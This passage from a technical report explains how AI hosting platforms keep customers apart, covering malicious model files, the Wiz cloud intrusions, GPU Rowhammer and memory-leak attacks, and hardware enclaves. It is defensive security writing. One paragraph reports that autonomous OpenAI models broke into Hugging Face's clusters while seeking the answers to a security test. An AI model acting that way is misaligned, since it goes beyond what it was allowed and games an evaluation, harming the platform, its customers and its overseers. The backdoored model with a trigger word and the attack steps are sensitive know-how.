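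Custom layers cause a similar problem. Keras, another library, lets a designer write one step of a model as an ordinary Python function and save it with the weights. Anyone who runs the model then runs the function. Newer versions of Keras refuse to load such layers unless the user allows them. Some models also come with separate Python files, because the standard software does not yet support their design.

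Pickle seems to be the more common route. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that 95% of the models flagged as hostile in a search of the public site Hugging Face used PyTorch, and the rest used Keras. Many of the flagged models may have been security researchers' experiments.

Even the text that comes with a model can contain code. A chat template arranges a conversation into the single string that the model expects, with markers to show who is speaking. Developers usually write it in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions. Jinja has a restricted mode for templates from untrusted sources, because an unrestricted template can reach the Python program that runs it. SGLang didn't use this mode, which led to the flaw CVE-2026-5760. An attacker could put a hostile template in a model file, where inspecting the weights wouldn't reveal it, and the template would run code on the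 server when SGLang used the model to rank documents.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only numbers and a description of them. Each file begins with a header that lists every table's name, number type, dimensions and position. If a table has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns of two-byte numbers, the header must reserve

4,096 × 11,008 × 2 = 90,177,536 bytes

The safetensors loader checks the size and copies the bytes into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function. The loader could still have bugs, so Hugging Face and two partners had the security company Trail of Bits audit it. But safetensors protects only the weights, and a model can still come with a template or Python files.

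### How a model got into Hugging Face's cluster

Hugging Face lets anyone upload a model and run it on the company's servers. Wiz's researchers copied GPT-2, a small open model, added code to its pickle file and uploaded it as a private model. When they asked it for a prediction, the server loaded the file and ran their code. The altered model still answered ordinary questions, but it carried out commands when a message contained a secret keyword. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked dangerous ones, but it still let people run the marked models.

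The code ran in a container under Kubernetes, software that spreads containers over a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and a pod is a set of containers that run together on one node. Hugging Face rented its nodes from AWS. An AWS machine can contact a local information service to get temporary credentials that prove its identity. The researchers contacted this service from their pod and got the node's credentials. With these they could list every pod in the cluster and read secrets, the stored passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other systems.

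The failed boundary was between a customer's pod and the identity of the machine running it. The information service accepted any request from the node, so the researchers didn't have to break out of the container. Wiz had seen this default setting so often that it had already built a training exercise around it. Wiz recommends a newer version of the service with a "hop limit", which makes the reply expire before it can travel the extra network step into a pod.

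Wiz took the secrets as proof that an attacker could move further through the cluster, but its account doesn't describe the researchers opening another customer's model. TechTarget later reported that the researchers had gained access to other customers' data, while Wiz's incident record says only that a malicious model "could have" done so.

The researchers found a separate fault in Spaces, where customers host small applications. A customer supplies a recipe, and Hugging Face uses it to build an image, a packaged copy of the application and its software. Running applications were well isolated, but the recipe could also run code during the build. The build machine could download or overwrite every image in an internal registry that held many customers' images. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with a hostile copy, though Wiz doesn't report having done this either.

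Hugging Face fixed the faults, tightened the separation between the areas where models run, and began using Wiz's products to look for similar problems. It considered banning pickle but decided not to because so many people still used the format. Instead, it scanned files, warned users and promoted safetensors, and it did not rule out a later ban.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an attacker got into the company's systems by a similar route in July 2026, this time by uploading a malicious dataset. The dataset's loading code and a template in its settings ran on a machine that processes datasets. The attacker then took over that machine, collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. The company found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with public models. When it published the report on July 16, it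 was still checking whether the attacker had reached customers' data.

The attacker was an autonomous AI agent. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI later identified the attackers as its own models, which had been looking for the answers to a security test. The report adds that there was no rule to reject pods that request dangerous privileges. Hugging Face has since introduced stricter rules for what may run on its clusters.

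### What differed at Replicate and SAP

Replicate, another hosting platform, lets customers upload a whole container holding a model and a small web server, so an attacker doesn't need a hostile pickle file to run code. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that the researchers' container had no special privileges on the node and no Kubernetes identity. The researchers therefore couldn't use the route they had taken at Hugging Face.

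Replicate ran a trusted helper program, called director, beside each model. It handled communication between the model and the rest of the platform, including a central queue that held many customers' requests. The model and the helper were in separate containers but shared a network, and the helper's traffic was unencrypted, so the researchers could read it from their container. They had no password for the queue, but they inserted their own commands into the connection that the helper had already opened.

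To test their access, the Wiz researchers intercepted a request from a second account of their own. They read the prompt and the reply, and showed that they could change the reply. This demonstrated access from one customer's account to another's. Wiz infers that an attacker could have done the same to all of Replicate's customers, and the shared queue strongly supports that inference.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate engineers nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke explain that they knew the helper's traffic needed encryption but put it off because they thought the containers' networks were isolated. They had overlooked that the model and the helper shared a network. On February 2, 2024, less than a day after Wiz advised it, Replicate removed the privileges that let model containers read and alter network traffic. By February 20, it was encrypting all internal traffic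 from the models' pods. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

SAP, a business software company, offers a service called AI Core for training and running models. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how researchers started with an ordinary training job, since customers' jobs can run any code. A filter kept the job away from SAP's internal network, but two settings let the researchers get around it.

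Several services on that network required no password. One revealed cloud keys in its settings. Six file stores held code and training data in folders named by customer ID. Another service could install software on the cluster, and the researchers used it to make themselves administrators. They could then read the credentials that customers had given SAP for other systems, such as their AWS accounts. An attacker could have used those credentials to move from SAP's platform into a customer's own cloud.

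The researchers listed files in real customers' folders, which goes further than the evidence from Hugging Face. Their example of credential theft uses credentials from their own account. Wiz says the research compromised no customer data, so it evidently doesn't count listing files as a compromise.

SAP took longer than Replicate to complete its repairs. Wiz reported the flaws on January 25, 2024, and SAP fixed the first one on February 16. Twelve days later, Wiz bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by May 15. According to Wiz, getting past the filter would have been a minor incident if the internal services had required authentication.

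### One model reaching its neighbors on Vertex AI

*ModeLeak*, by the Unit 42 research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on Google's Vertex AI, where companies train and run models. A customer's work belongs to a project, and Google runs the deployed models in a linked project that it manages. The researchers imported a model whose settings pointed to a hostile container image and deployed it in their own test project.

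The model ran under a service account, an identity for programs, with read-only access. The service account could view the clusters in the linked project, including one where other models were running. It could also download the images of every model deployed from the researchers' project and copy the storage folders containing the trained weights, including the adapters of tuned language models. Google had disabled the export button for those models on its website, but the restriction didn't apply to the service account.

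A second flaw involved custom training jobs, which ran under another service account. By default, that account could read all of the project's stored files and database tables. An employee with permission only to start training jobs could therefore read data the company never meant to give them.

Neither test crossed from one customer to another. The researchers took models that other teams had deployed in the same project. They also used information from the training job to download restricted images from Google's internal repositories, but couldn't tell how far that access went. In their most realistic example, a data scientist deploys a poisoned model from a public site, and the attacker who made it could then steal the company's other models without an account there.

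The distinction between projects and customers may not help a software firm's own clients. If the firm keeps each client's adapter in the same project, the hostile model can take all the adapters, along with any client data the adapters have memorized. Google fixed both flaws, though Unit 42 doesn't describe the changes. Unit 42 advises companies to keep test models and live models in different projects, and to let very few people deploy models alongside sensitive ones.

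### Container escapes and the 2026 tests of AI clouds

Nvidia's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to the graphics processor, has been another weakness of GPU servers. Part of it runs outside the container with full control of the host, the machine that runs the containers. If a customer's container can exploit a flaw in this part, it can take over the host.

The first such flaw, CVE-2024-0132, became public in September 2024. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) classifies it as a time-of-check time-of-use error, which means an attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. Nvidia issued a fix, but Trend Micro found it incomplete.

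Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reported another escape in July 2025, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. A privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the customer's container image, including one that could make it load code from that image. Wiz took over a test machine this way. At a real provider, an attacker could read the data of every customer whose containers share the host, but if each customer has a separate virtual machine, the attacker would only take over a machine they were already renting.

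Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8, but some providers didn't install it. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. At several of them, a test program escaped from its container and took control of the virtual machine that hosted it. The researchers did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the tests don't show whether that was possible.

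Their worst finding involved several ordinary mistakes by one provider. It ran different customers' containers on the same nodes under shared Kubernetes controls, which the makers of its software advise against. That software was more than two years out of date, and the provider hadn't properly blocked traffic between customers. The researchers found three possible ways to run code in another customer's area. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own.

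One of their neighbors on that cluster was a company that sold access to open models through the relay OpenRouter. Nanos and colleagues infer that an attacker could have read the prompts of the company's customers and altered the replies. Some coding agents carry out commands in a reply without asking the user, so an altered reply could have run the attacker's code on the computer of someone who had never heard of the GPU provider.

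Another provider exposed information about real customers. Its dashboard showed each customer only their own logs and performance figures, but fetched them with a key that worked for everyone's data. The researchers used the key to retrieve records about banks, phone companies and a national intelligence agency. The data they list includes GPU usage, project names and request counts, but no prompts or weights. Both this provider and the one with the shared cluster fixed their faults. Since each of these findings comes from one company, they don't show how common such mistakes are.

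### Defenses, from the file to the network

A platform can refuse pickle and accept only safetensors, which removes the easiest way to run code and hardly affects speed. The platform then has to supply the code that runs the model, so customers can't bring unusual model designs. This restriction wouldn't have helped Replicate or SAP, because their customers paid to run their own code. A safe format also doesn't show who made the file. Unit 42 warns that companies that fetch models by name alone can deploy an attacker's model.

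If a platform has to accept pickle, it can scan files before loading them. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, now works with Hugging Face and is adding support for specialized scanners such as picklescan and ModelScan. A scanner can look for functions known to be dangerous, but Python has thousands of functions, and an attacker needs only one that is missing from the scanner's list. Allowing only the few functions that ordinary models need is safer. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that enforces such an allowlist during loading, though it may reject harmless models with unusual parts.

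Scanners can also fail on damaged files. Python executes a pickle's instructions in order, so hostile code near the beginning can run before a later error stops the loading. A scanner that stops at the error and reports nothing would miss that code. And a warning doesn't protect a platform that runs the file anyway, as Hugging Face did in 2024.

The platform should therefore assume that some hostile code will run, and confine it. Containers on one machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or in a privileged helper can expose them all. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier between customers and recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtual machines. Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines on shared hardware less risky than containers but still risky, and their findings include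 escapes from virtual machines.

Stronger separation can be expensive if every virtual machine gets its own GPU, because customers with little traffic can no longer share one. Providers can instead divide a GPU between virtual machines, but this requires isolation inside the GPU.

Narrow permissions limit the damage after an escape. A model that only answers requests needs to read its own weights and return a reply, and usually doesn't need a cloud identity. Narrowing permissions requires no extra computing power, but someone has to work out what each program needs. The default settings at AWS and Google gave the researchers far more access than that.

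Separate networks and registries make it harder for an attacker to move from one system to another. The provider can block traffic between customers unless a service needs it, and require a password even on the internal network. It can also keep customers' images in separate registries, or at least stop a build from overwriting someone else's images. Nanos and colleagues recommend fully reinstalling physical machines between customers, including the network card. Some of these cards contain a small computer, which can stay infected after the provider has wiped the server. The researchers found at least one host on which a customer could reach this computer.

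### The PEACH framework

In 2022, before any of these attacks, Wiz published PEACH, a method for reviewing how well a cloud service separates its customers. *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications* lists four questions to ask about each interface that customers can use: how complex it is, whether customers share it or each have a copy, what kind of barrier separates them, and how well the provider has built that barrier.

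Complexity here means how much control customers have over what the system does with their input. Wiz's *How to leverage generative AI in cloud apps* puts a drop-down menu at the simple end and running any code at the complex end. By this measure, an upload page for pickle models is among the most complex interfaces, although it looks like an ordinary file upload form.

To judge how well a provider has built its barriers, Wiz uses five factors, whose initials spell PEACH. Each of them was weak in at least one of the attacks:

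| Factor | What the provider should do | Where it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Give customers and machines as few permissions as possible | A pod at Hugging Face could use its node's identity |
| Encryption | Encrypt each customer's data with a separate key | Replicate's queue held many customers' prompts in readable form |
| Authentication | Require a key unique to each customer | SAP's file stores required no password |
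| Connectivity | Block traffic between machines by default | A GPU provider left paths open between customers |
| Hygiene | Remove unneeded passwords, software and logs | A service at SAP revealed cloud keys in its settings |

Wiz's *Improving Tenant Isolation* offers three remedies. The provider can simplify the interface, strengthen the barriers, or give each customer a separate copy of a shared component. A platform simplifies the interface when it accepts only safetensors, and it strengthens the barriers when it puts each container in its own virtual machine.

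In PEACH's guide to generative AI, Wiz says customers can always share a foundation model, but never one tuned on a single customer's data. They can share a searchable collection of documents if the provider wrote everything in it. If customers can add to it, they need separate collections, because one customer could plant instructions that affect another's answers.

Such a review depends on the provider knowing how its own system works. In January 2024, Replicate would probably have said that its models' networks were isolated. Wiz therefore also recommends automatic tests to check that the running system matches the design. A provider could regularly upload a harmless model that tries to reach the internal queue, the registry and a second test account, and raise an alarm if any attempt succeeds.

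## Sharing the graphics processor itself

Some operators run several customers' programs on the same GPU to avoid leaving it idle. The customers' own code runs on the chip, so the chip and its driver, the software that controls it, have to keep the programs apart. With a shared hosted language model, by contrast, customers only send text to the provider's program.

### Four ways to divide a GPU

Time-slicing lets programs take turns using the whole GPU, often for 250 milliseconds at a time. A waiting program's data stays in GPU memory. Page tables, which translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations, stop programs from reading each other's data. But two tenants' data can still lie side by side on the same memory chip.

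NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on a GPU at once, which makes better use of it if none of them can fill it alone. The programs have separate memory addresses but compete for the caches and for bandwidth, the rate at which data moves to and from memory.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits some of NVIDIA's server GPUs into as many as seven hardware partitions. Each has its own processing units, share of the cache and channels to memory. Lenovo Press describes MIG on the H100 as "securely partitioning the GPU". But a busy tenant can't borrow a neighbor's idle partition.

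The last option is a whole GPU for each tenant. In outline, the four compare as follows:

| Method | Memory | Caches and bandwidth | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate addresses, same chips | Shared in turns | Can stop every program |
| MPS | Separate addresses, same chips | Shared at the same time | Can stop every program |
| MIG | Separate channels | Mostly separate | Mostly confined to a partition |
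| Whole GPU | Separate | Separate, except on the host | Confined to the GPU |

The damage from a fault also depends on the model of GPU. According to NVIDIA, a memory error that an A100 or H100 can't correct affects only the programs that encounter it. On the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds rent out, one such error stops every running program, and someone has to reset the GPU.

### LeftoverLocals: reading what the last program left behind

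Page tables don't protect every kind of memory on a GPU. Each group of processing units has a small, fast scratchpad called local memory, where programs keep numbers they are about to reuse. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that some GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs. An attacker on the same machine could read the leftover data with fewer than ten lines of code and no special permissions. The fault resembles Cloudflare's stale cache pages, except that an attacker could collect this data at will.

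The researchers tested 11 devices and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected, and the researchers saw no leak on the Intel hardware they tested. Earlier studies had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, which may be why NVIDIA had already dealt with the problem.

The size of the leak follows from the hardware. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 groups of processing units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, or about 5.5 megabytes in total. The test model, with seven billion parameters, ran about 33 layers for a query, and the attacker could read the scratchpads after each one:

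33 × 5.5 ≈ 181 megabytes per query

Trail of Bits used this leak to follow another user's conversation with a model running in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. The attacker first collected about 80 megabytes of leaked weights, enough to recognize which public model the victim was using, and could then download it in full. The model's last layer multiplies its weights by a list of numbers that takes up only about 4 kilobytes, small enough to fit in local memory. The attacker stole this list and repeated the multiplication to get the next word of the model's reply to the victim.

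The recovered text had some repeated, missing and wrong words but was easy to follow. The attack also worked between containers. However, the researchers had replaced llama.cpp's code for this multiplication with a more conventional version that kept the whole list in local memory. They say a more complicated attack would work on the original code, but they didn't demonstrate one.

Clearing local memory after each program prevents the leak, but reduces speed somewhat. One AMD driver already did this, but as a separate task, so an attacker's program could run after the victim's program and before the memory was cleared. The GPU has to run the program and clear its memory in one uninterrupted step. By January 2024, Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 laptop still leaked. Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and Imagination had released a fix in December. AMD planned to release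 a fix in March 2024 but leave it off by default, according to SecurityWeek. Without a fix, users would have to add memory-clearing code to every GPU program themselves, including those in libraries they didn't write.

### GPUHammer: changing another tenant's model

Clearing memory can't stop an attack that changes data without accessing it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells and refresh the charges many times a second. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, charge leaks from nearby rows and a bit there may flip. This is called Rowhammer, and researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for a decade.

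Rowhammer is an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly activating nearby rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of it on a separate graphics card, an A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. A flip took at least 12,300 activations of a single row within one refresh period. The tests produced only eight flips across four sections of memory, but the flips were repeatable, so an attacker could find a vulnerable location in their own memory and wait for someone else's data to be stored there.

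The attack assumed that attacker and victim took turns on a time-sliced GPU with error correction switched off. It also assumed that they used a common memory manager that immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. The attacker frees the vulnerable memory, the manager assigns it to the victim's model, and the attacker hammers the neighboring row.

The team tried this on five image classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of each model before the attack and after a flip in one of two positions. For each flip, the researchers made 50 attempts, moving the model a little each time, and reported the worst result:

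| Model | Before | Exponent bit flipped | Fraction bit flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. With the exponent flip, the models had lost over 99% of their accuracy on average after eight of the attacker's 50 attempts.

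The difference between the last two columns comes from how computers store fractions. These models used 16-bit numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024)

A weight of 0.5 has f = 0 and e = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit adds 16 to e, making it 11110, or 30. This multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and turns 0.5 into 32,768. The other flip in the table changes a fraction bit worth 64, which only turns 0.5 into about 0.53.

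Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If one weight is 32,768 and thousands of others are below 1, its product can dominate the sum, and later layers pass the error on. Most weights in a trained model are small, so their first exponent bit is 0, and the damaging flip is from 0 to 1. The researchers had no flip in the right place to do this to 32-bit weights, but they expected to find one if they searched more memory.

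### What error correction costs

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. On the A6000, each 16 bytes of data appear to have one byte of checks, which lets the GPU repair one wrong bit and detect two. The check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the 48 gigabytes. Lin and colleagues also found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

ECC would have corrected every bit flip in GPUHammer, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers to enable it. But *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default.

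GPUBreach made the flips much more dangerous by aiming them at page tables, which NVIDIA GPUs keep in the same memory as users' data. A flip in the attacker's own table can make one of their addresses point to another page table. The attacker can then edit that table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers stole cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from other programs. They also changed one instruction in a shared library, which reduced models' accuracy to zero without altering the weights.

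They then used the GPU to attack the host computer and gained administrator access to it. This worked even with the IOMMU turned on. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only with the IOMMU turned off, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

### GPUThor gets past the error correction

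All of these attacks failed with ECC on because they rarely flipped two bits close together. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to hammer the important rows much harder. The flip counts below are from A6000 GPUs with ECC off:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Works with ECC on | Furthest result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | No | Ruins a model |
| GeForge | 18 | No | Takes over the host, if the IOMMU is off |
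| GPUBreach | 45 | No | Takes over the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | No | Reads and changes the host's memory, if the IOMMU is off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Yes | Takes over the host |

With ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 errors on the A6000 that the GPU detected but couldn't repair, about one an hour. Each stopped every program on the GPU. If a cloud needs 20 minutes to recover each time, an attacker could keep the machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. After 18 hours of the attack, the GPU reported itself as defective.

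The test also produced one triple error. Three wrong bits can give the same ECC check result as a single wrong bit somewhere else, so the GPU "repaired" a fourth bit and continued with corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used this error to take over the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, they could also use some double errors, because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. Finding usable errors took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes. These takeovers assumed that the attacker had sole use of the GPU, so they don't show how well the method would work while another customer was using it.

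GPUThor works on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The researchers found no bit flips on seven other GPU models they tried, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30, and GPUHammer had found none on the A100. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* raises the possibility of a takeover on the A100, because that GPU uses a similar type of error correction. An attacker would first have to flip bits on an A100, which neither team has done.

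NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for researchers, relayed its new guidance that ECC "should not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself". The guidance also advises operators to turn on the IOMMU, watch for bursts of memory errors and review who shares each GPU. A driver update can't fully solve the problem.

### What leaks between partitions

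MIG prevents one tenant from hammering another's data by keeping their data in different parts of the memory. But partitions still share some hardware. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU so closely that the GPU can access the processor's memory directly. The chip counts how often the GPU reads each region of that memory and, by default, moves a region's data to the GPU's own, faster memory after 256 reads.

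All partitions share one pool of counters that track page reads, and the 256th read of a page normally triggers a move. Suppose a spy reads a page 254 times and waits. If a neighbor then uses enough other pages, the chip reassigns the spy's counter, and two more reads no longer trigger the move. The spy can detect this by timing and so learn that the neighbor was busy. The driver also leaks information, because it handles moves for all partitions and responds more slowly when a neighbor gives it work.

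The researchers could tell from these delays which of several language models a neighbor was running, with around 90% accuracy or more. They also estimated how many tokens the model processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but did not recover any text. The attack requires a GH200 whose tenants run in containers under one driver. NVIDIA's stronger option, a virtual GPU with a separate driver for each tenant, isn't available on machines with this type of processor.

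NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share the link between the chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require a shared link. NVIDIA is right that a model's name and a prompt's length are minor secrets for most customers, but a tenant would still expect a hardware partition to hide them.

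MPS has weaker boundaries. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) demonstrates a covert channel between two MPS programs on the V100, A100 and H100. In a covert channel, both programs cooperate to pass a message that the system should block, so this result alone doesn't show that one tenant can spy on an unwilling neighbor. Even whole GPUs in the same server aren't completely separate. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a timing signal between two GPUs that use the same host memory.

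### How often strangers share a GPU

Nobody seems to have published how often clouds run unrelated customers' programs on the same GPU. The largest clouds probably do it rarely. In 2024, Trail of Bits thought AWS and Azure were unlikely to offer shared GPUs, except perhaps through virtual GPUs that divide the hardware, but it had no conclusive evidence. Google paid the GPUBreach team a $600 reward. heise online's *GPUBreach* compares this with the $43,000 Google sometimes pays for serious flaws in its Chrome browser. The small reward suggests that Google saw little danger to its own services.

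The Next Web calls time-sharing between users common in cloud AI services but gives no figures. GPUHammer points to Google's Kubernetes service, which supports time-slicing. But a customer would normally use time-slicing to divide a GPU among programs in its own cluster, so the people sharing it would be colleagues or the customer's own clients. People who don't trust each other are more likely to share a GPU on a university cluster or at a small hosting company.

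All these attacks also require the attacker to run code on the GPU, or at least on its host, so someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model can't carry them out. A customer who can upload a model may be able to, if the platform lets uploaded models include their own code, as Replicate did.

An attacker using GPUBreach or GPUThor could take over a host and reach the other customers on it, even if each customer's container has its own GPU. Separate virtual machines limit the damage, as they do with the container escapes in NVIDIA's toolkit.

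The risk is therefore greatest on GDDR6 workstation cards in machines where strangers run their own code in containers, especially with ECC off. Providers of such machines should give each customer a separate virtual machine and GPU. MIG on an A100 or H100 is a reasonable, cheaper choice for customers who can tolerate a neighbor learning roughly how busy they are.

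## Hardware enclaves for shared inference, and the NEAR AI breach

A tenant with its own virtual machine and GPU is fairly safe from its neighbors, but the company that runs the machine can still read everything on it, because the hypervisor, the program that creates virtual machines, normally has access to their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is meant to remove that access. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's H100 and later server GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU.

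Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says enclaves separate three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it, and the customer controls the data. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, the customer still has to trust AMD's hardware and firmware, the cryptography, and whoever physically holds the machine. The cloud provider usually holds the machine, so the customer assumes that the provider might misuse its hypervisor but won't attach equipment to the memory chips. The customer also has to trust the software inside the enclave, which can read every prompt.

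### One request through an enclave

Suppose the travel agency moves its assistant to a service that runs in enclaves. Before sending a prompt, its software asks the server for an attestation, a signed hardware statement of which software is running. The processor has already computed a measurement, which is a hash of the software it loaded at startup. That software has generated a pair of keys and kept the private one in encrypted memory. The server returns

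report = Sign(measurement, public key, challenge)

where the challenge is a random number from the agency that stops the server from reusing an old report. The agency's software checks that the signature comes from a genuine Intel or AMD processor and that the measurement matches software the agency has decided to trust. The GPU produces its own report. In the design that *C8s* (2026) proposes, the server combines the two, and a checking service verifies both.

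The agency then encrypts its prompt so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The gateway and load balancer forward the prompt but cannot read it. Inside the enclave, the processor decrypts the prompt and encrypts it again to send it over the link to the GPU, which decrypts it. Prefill and decode run on unencrypted data. The reply returns to the agency encrypted.

The attested software has to delete the prompt afterwards, because the hardware doesn't enforce deletion. The agency can rely on the software to do this only if someone has read the code. Deleting everything after a reply also prevents the service from reusing the KV cache when the traveller sends a second message.

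The check can also succeed for one machine while the prompt goes to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on these diversion attacks. An attestation shows what software a server runs but not where the server is, so an attacker with one compromised machine may be able to relay a genuine report from a healthy one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the encrypted connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp.

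### How Apple's and Google's designs differ

Apple and Google both run services of this kind for people's phones. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system introduced in 2024 that runs on servers with Apple's own chips. A phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in a public log can read it. Apple can add to this log but can't secretly edit it. Apple also publishes the program files and some of the source code for researchers to examine. It may take up to 90 days to publish the files after a release enters the log, so a release could handle requests before outsiders have seen it. Researchers could still find a malicious logged release later.

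A phone using Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, holds a public key that Google has built into the phone's software or settings. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit by the security company NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), reports that a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data for a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation, so the phone relies on Google's own check.

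Anderson and colleagues concluded that a rogue administrator would find it very hard to access users' data, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still decide to expose it. They consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the model. Their review took 100 person-days and did not cover the AMD platform that protects Google's ordinary processors.

Outsiders could inspect less of Google's system than of Apple's. At launch, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) offered hashes of the programs and access for invited auditors. A hash can confirm that two copies of a program are identical, but it does not show what the program does. Google said it also planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

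Both companies also try to stop an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. Apple routes requests through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address, and uses single-use credentials that prove a phone may use the service without identifying it. Each phone encrypts its request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it. If there were 1,000 servers and each request were encrypted for a random ten, one compromised server could decrypt about 1% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. Google also uses outside relays and anonymous tokens. The NCC auditors found that timing might identify some users at the relay, though they rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users hides the signal.

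In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced a third arrangement, in which Apple's software runs on Google Cloud with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In addition to the enclaves, Apple keeps a ledger of every machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so a stolen Intel key would not be enough to fake the attestation. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

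| | Apple's own servers | Apple on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the phone relies on | Measurements in a public log | Apple-approved software and two hardware suppliers | A key that Google's systems control |
| What outsiders can inspect | Program files and some source code | Program files | Hashes, with more for invited auditors |
| Defense against steering | Outside relay, anonymous credentials, small server groups | Same requirement | Outside relay, anonymous tokens |
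| What remains on trust | Apple's chips and its control of software | Apple's software, several makers' hardware, Google's buildings | Google as a whole |

Apple also has outside auditors at Ernst & Young, who examined management's claims about the controls on how Apple sets up these servers. The examination covered the year to April 2026, according to Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026).

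### What confidential GPUs cost

Measurements of the slowdown from confidential mode range from almost nothing to about 40%, mainly because of differences in software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a rented H100. At a fixed rate of requests, confidential mode reduced total output by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper gives larger figures because it divides the loss by the output in confidential mode. The time to first token rose by 22% and 28%, respectively. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found overheads below 10% on an H100, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the newer H200.

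The reason for the trend is that the GPU calculates at nearly full speed in confidential mode, while communication with it becomes slower. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this on the B200, a later NVIDIA GPU. Telling the GPU to start one small program normally takes 3.45 microseconds, but 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command has to travel over an encrypted channel. vLLM needed about 185 such commands to decode one token for each request in a batch:

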